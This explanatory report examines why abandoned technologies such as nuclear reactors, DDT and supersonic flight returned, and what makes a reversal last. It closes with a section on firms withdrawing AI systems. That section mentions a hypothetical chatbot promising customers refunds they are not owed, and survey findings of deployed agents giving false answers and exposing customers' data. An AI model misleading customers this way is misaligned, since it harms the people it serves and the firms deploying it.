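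## Which abandoned technologies came back, and why?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, lawmakers or voters in Belgium, Switzerland, Italy and Taiwan turned against their countries' nuclear phase-outs. By early December 2026, none of these decisions had led to a closed reactor restarting or work beginning on a new one. Japan had by then restarted 15 of the 54 reactors it had before the Fukushima accident. South Africa resumed spraying houses with DDT four years after it stopped. The United States plans to let airliners fly faster than sound over land again, although no airline currently has a supersonic plane.

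A technology makes a legal return when a rule that prevents its use is removed, and a physical return when people use it again. After a legal return, somebody still has to pay for the equipment and find people to run it.

### Japan's slow restarts

Japanese owners must upgrade a reactor to stricter safety standards and satisfy a new regulator before restarting it. The first reactor restarted in 2015, and 14 were running by the end of 2024. On 9 February 2026, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) restarted unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the country's largest nuclear power station. This was TEPCO's first restart since the disaster at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The table uses figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026), and its last row is the remainder of the original 54 reactors.

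| Status in February 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Running | 15 |
| Initial approval, not yet running | 3 |
| Under review | 6 |
| Owner has not applied to restart | 8 |
| Closed for good | 22 |

Japan has restarted just over a quarter of its reactors in 15 years. Nuclear power supplied about 9% of its electricity in 2024, compared with almost 30% before the accident. The government wants about 20% by 2040, which could take up to 30 of the 32 reactors that can still run.

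That target became harder to reach in September 2026. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, reports that Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after falsifying data about their earthquake resistance. The company's president and chairman resigned. In July the government had announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s, but new ones would take many years to build.

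An approved reactor can be difficult to start after a long shutdown. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had been idle for almost 14 years when TEPCO began starting it in January 2026. An alarm sounded within hours, and the company suspended the attempt, according to Nuclear News' *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026).

Construction problems have delayed other restarts. TEPCO had planned to restart unit 7 at the same station by 2030, but in November 2026 it postponed this by more than a year because it was behind schedule on a facility to protect the reactor against terrorist attacks (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, 2026). At the Tokai 2 plant, builders found gaps in the concrete of a sea wall's foundations in 2023. The owner had to change the design, and safety work due to finish in December 2026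 will now last until February 2029 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

Japan's nuclear regulator has relaxed a deadline to keep a restarted reactor running. Owners had five years to build an anti-terrorism facility, starting from the approval of its construction plan. In August 2026 the regulator said it would count the five years from the start of operation instead. According to RYT9, a Thai news service (2026), this spares Onagawa 2, one of Japan's 15 restarted reactors, a shutdown expected in December.

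### Four countries changed course without restarting a reactor

| Country | Change in law or policy | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Parliament repealed the phase-out law, May 2025 | A deal with the reactors' owner |
| Taiwan | Legislature raised the maximum licence from 40 to 60 years, May 2025; voters backed nuclear power, November 2026 | Safety inspections and permission to restart |
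| Switzerland | Parliament voted to lift the ban on new plants, June 2026 | Voters' approval |
| Italy | Parliament passed a framework law, September 2026 | Detailed rules, sites and investors |

Belgium kept closing reactors after its parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal the phase-out law that required their closure. Tihange 1 shut at the end of September and Doel 2 in December. Doel 1 had already closed in February, so three of the country's seven reactors shut that year.

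The two reactors still running, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, stayed open under an earlier agreement. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that their operator submitted detailed safety studies in December 2024, then took each reactor offline for about three months of inspection and maintenance. They can now run until 2035. A vote in May 2025 left very little time for the same studies and maintenance at reactors due to close that year.

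The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors from the French company Engie, including the closed ones, and take on the cost of dismantling them. The two sides signed a letter of intent in April 2026 and aimed to agree the main terms by 1 October. They have postponed that date twice, most recently to 12 December, because they disagree about the price. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the prime minister has drafted laws for a compulsory takeover if the talks fail. Buying the closed reactors would let the government stop their dismantling, but they still would not be ready to run.

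In 2018, Taiwanese voters struck down a legal requirement to end nuclear power by 2025. The government still let each reactor close when its 40-year licence expired, and the last one shut in May 2025. That same month, the legislature allowed owners to apply to run reactors for another 20 years.

On 28 November 2026, Taiwanese voters again supported nuclear power, by 7.4 million votes to 4.6 million. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that the result does not automatically repeal the remaining phase-out provisions or authorise a restart. The cabinet said it respected the result and would speed up renewable energy, but the state power company is preparing to restart its Maanshan plant. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that inspections and further reviews remain, and that the economy minister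 has named 2028 as the earliest restart date.

Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that parliament voted to lift the ban on new nuclear plants. The four existing reactors can already run for as long as they meet safety standards. After the vote, opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures to challenge the repeal, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Even if voters confirm the repeal, no company has to build a plant.

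Italy has the furthest to go in restoring nuclear power. It gave up its four reactors after the 1987 referendum, and in 2011, three months after Fukushima, voters rejected a plan to return. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that a new law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, but authorises no reactors. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors. It never stopped using nuclear electricity, because it imports a lot of electricity from neighbouring countries with reactors. Those imports made the phase-out easier and make a return less urgent.

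### Why restarting is easier than building

Restarting an idle reactor saves more money when gas is expensive. The Energy Information Administration estimates that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 could replace 62 billion cubic feet of imported gas a year, which contains about 64 trillion British thermal units (Btu) of energy. If gas costs $10 per million Btu, the reactor saves roughly $640 million a year, and at $20 it saves roughly $1.3 billion. The owner has already paid to build it, so these savings only have to cover safety upgrades and running costs.

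Italy's government hopes to use small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Industry estimates reported by ABC News put the cost of a 300-megawatt reactor at $3.5–7 billion. If it ran 90% of the time, it would replace about a quarter as much gas as the Japanese reactor, saving $160 million a year with gas at $10 a unit. Those savings would take 22 to 44 years to cover the construction cost, or 11 to 22 years if the gas price doubled. Interest, staff and fuel would make it take longer. A rise in gas prices that clearly justifies restarting a reactor may therefore not justify building a new one, particularly if investors expect prices to fall before it opens.

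American companies are also trying to revive closed nuclear plants. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, describes several cases in *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026). The Palisades plant in Michigan moved from decommissioning back to operating status in August 2025. Another restart is planned at Three Mile Island to supply electricity to Microsoft, using the reactor that was not damaged in the 1979 accident. That reactor ran for decades afterwards and closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

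### More nuclear capacity closed than opened in 2025

Despite the many announcements in favour of nuclear power, the world's capacity had not yet grown in 2025. Russia, India and China each connected one new reactor, while Belgium closed three, Russia three and Taiwan one. GRS calculates that total capacity fell by 1,066 megawatts, or about 0.3%. *Nuclear power's loud-but-quiet year* (Kaufman, 2025) reports figures from the consultancy BloombergNEF that show nearly the same net loss for the first 11 months, with 1.8 gigawatts added and 2.8 retired.

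Reactor closures and openings in a given year mostly reflect decisions made years earlier. Three of the reactors that closed were Russian units of only 12 megawatts each, so counting reactors exaggerates the retreat from nuclear power. BloombergNEF expected no closures in 2026 and more openings than closures until 2029. But most of the new plants are in Asia, and China, which had 29 reactors under construction by GRS's count, never abandoned nuclear power. If world nuclear capacity grows over the next few years, it will be mainly because some countries kept building, and only slightly because others reversed their decisions to stop.

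### DDT returned to South Africa when its replacement failed

South Africa began spraying DDT on the inside walls of houses in the 1940s. The spraying almost eliminated *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that bites people indoors and then rests on the walls. In 1996 the malaria programme switched to a pyrethroid. Officials worried about DDT's environmental effects, and residents disliked the stains it left, which some covered with fresh plaster.

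Recorded malaria cases then rose to about 64,600 in 2000. *Anopheles funestus* had reappeared in KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, and researchers found it alive in houses the programme had sprayed. These mosquitoes had enzymes that broke down pyrethroids but did not protect them from DDT. The programme went back to DDT in 2000, and cases fell.

South Africa's programme could return to DDT because its mosquitoes had a kind of pyrethroid resistance that did not protect them against DDT. The two chemicals attack the same part of an insect's nerve cells, and DDT would not have worked against the mosquitoes that have a mutation there protecting them against both.

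It is much harder to say how many cases DDT prevented. The standard malaria drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, was also failing by 2000 because the parasite had become resistant. In early 2001 KwaZulu-Natal replaced it with artemether-lumefantrine, which cured nearly everyone. A better drug also prevents new cases, since mosquitoes pick up the parasite by biting infected people. Floods in early 2000 had also left more places for mosquitoes to breed, and a spraying campaign began in neighbouring Mozambique later that year.

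Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005) examined records from four health facilities in the province, in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa*. In the year after both changes, malaria outpatient visits fell by 85%. Suppose DDT multiplies the number of cases by s and the new drug multiplies it by d. The records only tell us that

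s × d = 0.15

The 85% fall in cases doesn't show how much DDT and the drug each contributed. DDT alone might have cut cases by 70%, with the drug halving the rest, or the drug alone might have cut them by 70%, with DDT halving the rest. If better weather also reduced cases, DDT and the drug together would account for less of the fall.

The earlier rise in malaria, from 1996 to 2000, can't all be blamed on the switch from DDT to a pyrethroid either, because a malaria drug was failing at the same time. The evidence that the pyrethroid had failed is stronger, because researchers found live mosquitoes on the sprayed walls. That was a good reason to change insecticides again, even though nobody can say exactly how much the return to DDT achieved.

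The return was also partial, as sprayers used DDT mainly in traditional mud-walled houses and kept pyrethroids for painted walls, where DDT stains show. Spraying teams already visited the houses every year, so the programme had to change only the chemical. It could switch back because DDT was still legal for malaria control, an exception that the Stockholm Convention later preserved.

### Can airliners fly supersonically over land again?

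In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. The agency proposed the first of two new rules in July 2026. The FAA's *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* explains that this rule would allow aircraft to fly supersonically if they kept the sonic boom from reaching the ground. The second rule would set noise limits for take-off, landing and supersonic cruise. The FAA hopes to complete both by mid-2027, and the ban remains in force until then.

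One way to keep a boom off the ground is Mach cutoff, which depends on the fact that sound travels faster in warm air. The speed of sound in metres per second is roughly

c = 20.05 √T

where T is the temperature in kelvins. At a typical cruising height of 11 kilometres, the air is at about 217 K (−56 °C) and sound travels at 295 metres per second. Near the ground, at 288 K (15 °C), it travels at 340. As a boom descends into warmer air, it bends upwards. If the aircraft flies faster than 295 metres per second but slower than 340, the boom turns back before it reaches people below. In still air, this allows speeds up to about Mach 1.15, or 1.15 times the local speed of sound, although wind and weather change the limit.

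Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated the technique in January 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1. The technique would save a modest amount of time. A jet cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers the 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to New York in about 4 hours 25 minutes, ignoring take-off and landing. At the Mach cutoff limit of about 1,225 kilometres an hour, the same distance takes about 3 hours 15 minutes. Halving the journey time, which the FAA says supersonic flight could do, would require about Mach 1.7 on this route, and at that speed the boom would reach the ground.

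Airliners could fly that fast over land only if they made a quieter boom. NASA built its X-59 research aircraft to reduce the boom to something like the sound of a car door closing. The X-59 first broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026, and NASA plans to fly it over communities and survey residents about the noise. The surveys should last long enough to show whether people tire of it, as residents of Oklahoma City may have in 1964.

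No supersonic airliner has carried passengers since 2003. A quieter sonic boom would remove only one of the obstacles Concorde faced. Concorde's makers can't simply restart production, and most of the surviving aircraft are in museums, so manufacturers would still have to design, test and certify a new aircraft and then persuade airlines to pay for its fuel.

### Why some came back and others did not

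| Technology | Main reasons for return | What made it feasible | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT in South Africa | The substitute stopped working | Trained sprayers and a legal exemption | Resumed in 2000 |
| Reactors in Japan | Expensive imported fuel and rising demand | Intact reactors and experienced operators | 15 restarted |
| Reactors in Taiwan | Expensive imported fuel and rising demand | Recently closed reactors | None restarted |
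| New reactors in Italy | Energy security, climate targets and rising demand | A new legal framework, but no usable plants | None |
| Supersonic airliners | Claimed fix for sonic booms | A proposed change in the law and test aircraft | None |

South Africa had the clearest reason to return to DDT, because the substitute was failing in people's homes and the malaria programme could switch back within a season. Gas, the main substitute for nuclear power, still works well but is less attractive when imports are expensive or uncertain. Ordinary airliners have not failed, which may be the biggest weakness in the case for bringing back supersonic passenger flights.

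Fuel prices only partly explain the nuclear returns. War with Iran pushed up gas prices from the end of February 2026. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that by August Taiwan's state power company had spent over $2 billion more on gas than it would have at prewar prices, and business groups were calling for a faster restart. But Taiwan had extended the maximum licence nine months before the war, and TEPCO had restarted its reactor almost three weeks before it, so the war strengthened campaigns that already existed. Belgium fits the price explanation better, because its government began negotiating to keep two reactors open after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

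Supporters in Japan, Taiwan and Italy also cite electricity demand from data centres. That argument is harder to judge because it depends on forecasts, and American utilities once ordered far too many reactors because they expected demand to keep growing quickly. A restart is less risky than a new plant because it can begin supplying power sooner and costs less if the forecast is wrong.

Idle equipment makes a return possible but doesn't guarantee one. In February 2026, the owners of eight of Japan's usable reactors had not applied to restart them. They would have to spend money on upgrades before knowing whether the regulator would approve, and a local court or governor might still keep the reactor shut. Lifting a ban can have even less effect when hardly anyone wants to use the technology. If the US government had gone through with its 2025 plan to loosen the asbestos ban, it would have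 affected very few companies, because most had switched to other materials long before.

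## What makes a reversal last?

The equation in the first section predicts that a technology will always recover once people adopt and quit at their old rates again, however few users it has left. It assumes that non-users are as likely to adopt when nobody else uses the technology as when almost everybody does. If adoption depends on existing users, a temporary shock can have a permanent effect.

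### How a temporary shock can do permanent damage

Suppose people adopt a technology only through contact with someone who already uses it:

dS/dt = βS(1 − S) − dS

As before, S is the share of users and d is the quitting rate. The new term, β, is how quickly contact leads to adoption. With β = 1 and d = 0.16, S settles at 1 − d/β, or 84%. If a scare drives S down to 1%, it grows back, because each remaining user still recruits about one new user a year while only 16% of users quit.

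Now suppose new users also need a supporting base, such as repair shops, spare parts and trained operators, and that this base grows and shrinks with the number of users. Adoption then depends on S twice, once for the contact and once for the support:

dS/dt = βS²(1 − S) − dS

Use stops changing if S is zero or if βS(1 − S) = d. With the same values of β and d, the second condition becomes S² − S + 0.16 = 0, which has solutions at 20% and 80%. Use returns to 80% after a small disturbance, but 20% is a tipping point. At 30% use, new users join at a rate of 6.3% of the population a year and 4.8% quit, so use grows. At 10%, 0.9% join and 1.6% quit, so the supporting base shrinks, fewer people join, and use falls towards zero.

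| Years after the quitting rate returns to normal | Contact only, starting at 10% | Supporting base needed, starting at 30% | Supporting base needed, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 76% | 42% | 7% |
| 10 | 84% | 64% | 4% |
| 20 | 84% | 80% | 1% |

The length of a shock can matter as much as its severity. Suppose an accident raises the quitting rate, d, from 0.16 to 0.5 for a technology that needs a supporting base. After three years, use has fallen from 80% to 36%, but it recovers if d returns to 0.16. After six years, use is down to 14% and keeps falling even if d returns to 0.16. This example uses made-up numbers, so it shows that a temporary shock can have a permanent effect but doesn't indicate how often that happens.

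An outside sponsor can revive a technology whose use has fallen below the tipping point. If a government uses subsidies to bring in an extra 5% of non-users a year, a technology at 10% use passes the tipping point in less than three years. So the fall lasts only if nobody is willing and able to pay for a recovery.

### Fading away or disappearing

Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Technologies in Decline* that decline can be reversed. In one chapter, Koretsky divides a technology into materials, skills and meanings. Meanings include laws and what people think the technology is for. In "weak" decline, people have almost stopped using the technology but all three survive. British cycling in the 1970s and 1980s is an example, because people still had bicycles and knew how to ride them. In "strong" decline, at least one of the three is gone and somebody would have to recreate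 it. Koretsky admits that strong decline is hard to prove, since a manual or a retired expert may turn up.

Cloud seeding, the release of particles into clouds to bring on rain, declined and then came back. The US government funded it for about 25 years after the Second World War. Support collapsed after the press revealed that the United States had used it as a weapon in Vietnam, and a 1977 treaty banned its military use. But states and private companies kept small projects going to supply water and fight fires, which preserved the skills. From the 1990s, supporters promoted it as a response to global warming, and by 2010 Americans were seeding at least twice the area they had seeded at the earlier peak.

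The Soviet Union's Ural computers, popular in the 1960s, did not come back. Their chief designer left, other engineers followed, and the responsible ministry moved resources to a competing series. Customers switched to that series, and the remaining engineers gradually left or retired. Koretsky suggests it matters that the Ural had a replacement and cloud seeding did not, though two cases aren't enough to tell how much.

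Ending a technology can also take continuing work, which may last longer than the technology did. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, argue that governments usually have to create new rules to close a system down and look after what remains, such as nuclear waste.

### Six conditions for a lasting reversal

Six conditions might make it harder for a technology to return.

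An adequate substitute removes most users' reason to go back. When the European Union began phasing out incandescent light bulbs in 2009, manufacturers designed LED lamps to look like the old bulbs. Koretsky reports that the controversy over the phase-out ended only once LEDs matched the old bulbs in safety, light quality, ease of use and affordability.

A substitute can also keep improving after people have abandoned its rival. The cost of making a product often falls by a fixed proportion each time total output doubles. If that proportion is 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 51% of the original (0.8³), while the abandoned rival's cost stays the same. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power missed its chance in much this way. Solar panels and batteries have become far better since 1980, though reactors have got no worse.

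A technology is slower and more expensive to bring back once its facilities have been dismantled and the skills to run it have been lost. After the Soviet system collapsed, many nuclear specialists left Eastern Europe, and research cited by Koretsky describes a power station without enough skilled staff to run all its reactors. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, suggests that investors may return quickly after a ban ends but that skilled people take longer, because students have chosen other careers. The loss is less serious if the skills survive elsewhere. Italy, for example, could buy a reactor from a foreign company, whereas no company still makes Concorde.

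Liability can keep companies away from a technology even without a ban, as it did with asbestos. The threat of damages remains when the government changes, and a company that brought back a product already known to be dangerous would struggle to convince a court that it was unaware of the danger.

A law that is hard to repeal protects a reversal when opinion shifts. AI Impacts argues that even temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. A ban may also end only in part. In 1974, scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed most of them under strict guidelines after a conference the next year.

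That argument dates from 2023, before lawmakers in Belgium, Taiwan, Switzerland and Italy voted to undo parts of their nuclear phase-outs. A law is a weaker safeguard if the coalition behind it breaks up. Governments can also weaken safety rules without repealing a law. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that this is happening to nuclear regulation because of AI's demand for electricity.

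Coordination among rivals matters when a company that stops alone would lose its customers to the others. Suppose a manufacturer would lose $10 million by giving up a product alone but only $2 million if every competitor did the same. It might accept an industry-wide rule if it expected one eventually, but it would not stop before its competitors. The European light bulb rule covered every manufacturer, and Stegmaier and colleagues report that the lamp makers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed.

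Preventing an invention may not require worldwide coordination. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that innovative industries cluster in a few cities and usually don't move abroad when regulation crushes them. But it also argues that stopping the spread of an existing technology is harder, because other countries can copy it. An abandoned technology already exists, so coordination matters more for a reversal than for preventing an invention.

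A reversal is more likely to last if the people who still benefit from the technology are weak. Turnheim and Geels (2012), in *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions*, followed the British coal industry from 1913 to 1997 and treated its decline as a technical, economic, political and cultural process. In *The destabilisation of existing regimes*, they describe how outside pressure builds, the industry responds, and commitment to the old system gradually weakens. Isoaho and Markard (2020) found that coal declined within a few years once the industry's resistance collapsed. "Clean coal" had not delivered what was promised, and wind power was spreading rapidly.

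A technology can gain new beneficiaries long after the old ones have gone. Some of the world's largest technology companies now support nuclear power because they need electricity for their data centres, as Jamison (2026) describes in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*.

### Testing the conditions on ten cases

The table applies the six conditions to ten cases. An asterisk marks an exception, either a lasting reversal that lacked the condition or a failed reversal that had it. Liability counts only if the threat of damages was a main reason to stop.

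| Case | Adequate substitute | Plant or skills gone | Liability | Law hard to repeal | Rivals stopped too | Weak beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | | | | | | |
| Leaded gasoline in cars | Yes | Partly | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos in the US | Yes | Partly | Yes | No* | Partly | Yes |
| DDT on US crops | Yes | No* | No* | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Incandescent bulbs in the EU | Yes | Partly | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
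| Concorde | Yes | Yes | No* | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reactors in Italy | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | No* | Yes |
| **Undone** | | | | | | |
| Reactors in Japan | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| DDT in South African homes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud seeding in the US | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Alcohol in the US | No | Partly | No | Yes* | No | No |

An adequate substitute and weak beneficiaries are the only conditions for a lasting reversal that have no exceptions. They are related, because people with a good substitute lose less when a technology disappears and have less reason to fight for it.

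A law was neither necessary nor sufficient for a reversal to last. American companies had already stopped using almost all asbestos by the time the government banned the remaining uses in 2024. Prohibition was part of the US Constitution, but it lasted only from 1920 to 1933. Drinkers had no real substitute for alcohol, and brewers abroad and bootleggers at home kept making it.

Even so, Prohibition may have had a lasting effect on drinking. AI Impacts notes that Americans drank less after it ended than before it began. This fits the results of a wider search, in which the group checked several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and a burst of growth later made up the lost ground. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and jumped after 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The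 lack of better examples suggests that a technology can return without ever making up the lost time.

Comparing different uses of the same technology gives better evidence about the role of substitutes than comparing different technologies, such as light bulbs and reactors. People kept using leaded gasoline, asbestos and DDT longest where these were hardest to replace, as in small aeroplanes, chlorine plants and malaria control. The substances were just as toxic in the uses that ended sooner, so toxicity alone can't explain the difference.

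Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) lists "deployment without reversal" as one of four recurring characteristics of technology, though it calls them conjectures, not laws. The six lasting reversals are exceptions. In each case, people still knew how to make the technology, but that knowledge alone was not enough to bring it back.

### Were these technologies simply uneconomic?

A sceptic might object that people abandon technologies that bring little benefit and keep the useful ones. This objection applies particularly to lists of technological restraint, or decisions not to develop or use a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) collects dozens of examples, from nuclear-powered aircraft to an early Soviet version of the internet. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of these cases are cancellations rather than discontinuance.

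Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies become footnotes, and later observers assume they would never have worked. But Maas also accepts that some decisions resulted from cost, infighting, or a belief that the technology wasn't viable. The reasons are often disputable. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view that gasoline cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the limits of early batteries could explain it just as well.

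AI Impacts tries to exclude unprofitable technologies. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. One case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates what the United States loses by making reactors too expensive to build. It assumes that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the 4 billion megawatt-hours that Americans use each year, the saving would be

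0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

This estimate is a weak reply to the sceptic. It depends on American builders matching South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of their own. Even then, nuclear power would cost about the same as natural gas, according to the study, so a utility would gain almost nothing directly from choosing nuclear. The public would gain from cleaner air, but utilities can't charge for that. Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the biggest reason to doubt the group's cases is uncertainty about who would have captured the value.

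Germany is a better answer to the objection, because its reactors were already built. Research cited by AI Impacts estimates that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of generating electricity and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year. If those estimates are roughly right, Germany gave up a technology that was still worth using.

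Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming, is another possible exception. Korzekwa puts its potential benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion, although nobody has shown that it would be safe. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most experiments. But a taboo can weaken quickly, as this one did after a prominent scientist broke it in 2006 and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. Nobody has adopted geoengineering on a large scale, so it is better evidence about decisions not to adopt a technology than about decisions to abandon one.

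Restrictions can also make a technology unprofitable. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames regulation, although high interest rates and weak demand also made long projects more expensive. Korzekwa adds that building fewer reactors gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. By the time people reconsider a restriction, the technology may therefore no longer be profitable.

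The sceptic is probably right about much of the restraint literature, which offers few clear cases of people giving up large private profits. But the objection matters less for whether a reversal lasts. If a technology is unprofitable, there is good reason to expect it to stay abandoned, whether or not restrictions made it unprofitable.

### How much can ten cases show?

Very few people have studied these questions in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three resisted technologies that the group has investigated, and 11 more that it calls plausible but has not investigated. Maas has rated cases by how strong the restraint was, but describes the ratings as subjective.

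All six lasting reversals had an adequate substitute, but with so few cases, exceptions could still be common. If 39% of all lasting reversals had no adequate substitute, a random sample of six would still include no exceptions about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the six cases don't clearly rule out a share that high. They also weren't chosen at random, but are well-known examples that researchers had already studied.

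The pattern looks neater in hindsight than it was. South Africa's malaria programme had a substitute for DDT in 1996 that seemed to work, and the case is marked "No" in the table only because mosquitoes later survived the substitute. For a fair test, researchers would record the conditions when people stopped using the technology and then wait to see what happened. The South African case would then have been an exception to the pattern.

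"Lasted" also means only that a reversal has held so far. AI Impacts found that most of the evidence covers halts of about 50 years. Italy has gone without reactors for almost 40 years, and its parliament has now voted to prepare for new ones. If Italy builds one, its case will move to the lower half of the table.

The sample also includes few technologies that would have been very expensive to give up. A reader of Grace's *We can prevent progress* objected that none of the essay's examples combined little public concern, large economic costs and a need for fast global agreement. None of the lasting cases in the table combines all three either. Phasing out leaded gasoline required worldwide action, but countries took decades to do it, and good substitutes kept the cost down. We can therefore learn little from the table about whether people could permanently give up a technology that most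 of the economy depended on.

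## What do firms do when their AI systems fail?

Suppose an insurance company's chatbot starts promising customers refunds they aren't owed. If the chatbot is still being tested, the company can end the pilot, which is a cancellation. If customers already use it, the company can withdraw it. The company can also keep the chatbot but have an employee approve each reply, which is partial discontinuance. Or it can run the chatbot on another supplier's model. Only withdrawal could reduce the number of firms using AI, and only if the company has no other AI system.

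A rollback means withdrawing a deployed AI system or returning it to an earlier, more limited form. The term covers both a company that permanently drops its chatbot and one that brings it back a week later with fewer capabilities.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned AI systems in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of controversies involving AI and algorithms. In October 2025, 91 of its 2,109 entries described an AI system that an organisation had stopped building or using. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 AI practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and 5 others that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't.

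Organisations had deployed 85% of the systems in the database before dropping them, but only one of the 12 projects in the survey had reached deployment. The reasons for dropping them also differed, as the table shows, and many cases had several.

| Reason | Database (91 cases) | Survey (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Complaints or advice from users, staff or the public | 45 | 6 |
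| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems with data, design or performance | 23 | 11 |
| Changing priorities or weak support inside the organisation | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

Much of the difference probably comes from how cases enter each sample. The database exists to record harm, and reporters are more likely to hear that a system discriminated against people than that its developers ran short of data. Twelve cases from volunteers can't show what is typical either, but they suggest that many projects end for ordinary reasons before outsiders hear of them. Most of the twelve look like disenchantment rather than replacement, though three practitioners said outsourcing the work was cheaper or easier.

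An organisation's stated reason for withdrawing an AI system may not be the one that mattered most. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, worried about misinformation. According to Chappidi and Singh, when Stanford withdrew the model, a spokesperson issued a statement that mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

Only about 4% of the database's entries record an abandonment, so even public controversy seldom seems to end a system. The true share may be higher, since companies can withdraw a system without announcing it. But some withdrawals are temporary or partial. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that had returned or only been changed, so their 91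 cases make abandonment look more final than it often is.

### Three-quarters of companies report a rollback

In a survey of 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, reported in Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 74% of companies had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. The main causes were exposure of customers' data (31%), false or embarrassing answers (22%) and being unable to work out what had gone wrong (16%).

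It isn't clear whether the 74% refers to all the companies or only to those that had deployed an agent. Sinch reports that 62% had one in use, so if the 74% applies only to those companies, the share of all companies is about 46% (0.62 × 0.74).

A company also counts if it has rolled back just one of its agents. If each agent has a probability p of a rollback, and failures are independent, the chance that a company with n agents has had at least one is

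1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a 30% chance of being rolled back, independently of the others, a company with four agents has a 76% chance of rolling back at least one. So three-quarters of companies could have rolled back an agent even though most agents stayed in service.

This may help explain why the figure was even higher, at 81%, among companies that described their safety controls as fully mature, since they may run more agents. Sinch's explanation is that better monitoring catches failures that other companies miss. A Gartner analyst told CX Dive, a trade publication, that a high rollback rate was almost a positive, because companies discover some problems only once customers start using an agent. Running more agents and monitoring them better are both plausible explanations, but the survey doesn't test either.

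Reported rollback rates also varied widely by country, with 90% in Sinch's French sample and 63% in its North American one. French companies may have worse agents, or respondents may have understood "rolled back" differently. According to Sinch, even within the same companies, technical leaders reported more rollbacks than business leaders (77% against 69%).

Sinch, which sells communications services, concludes that poor communications infrastructure is the underlying problem. Its strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between companies' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI. But confidence is a poor measure of success, because 90% of the decision-makers said they were confident even though most had reported a rollback.

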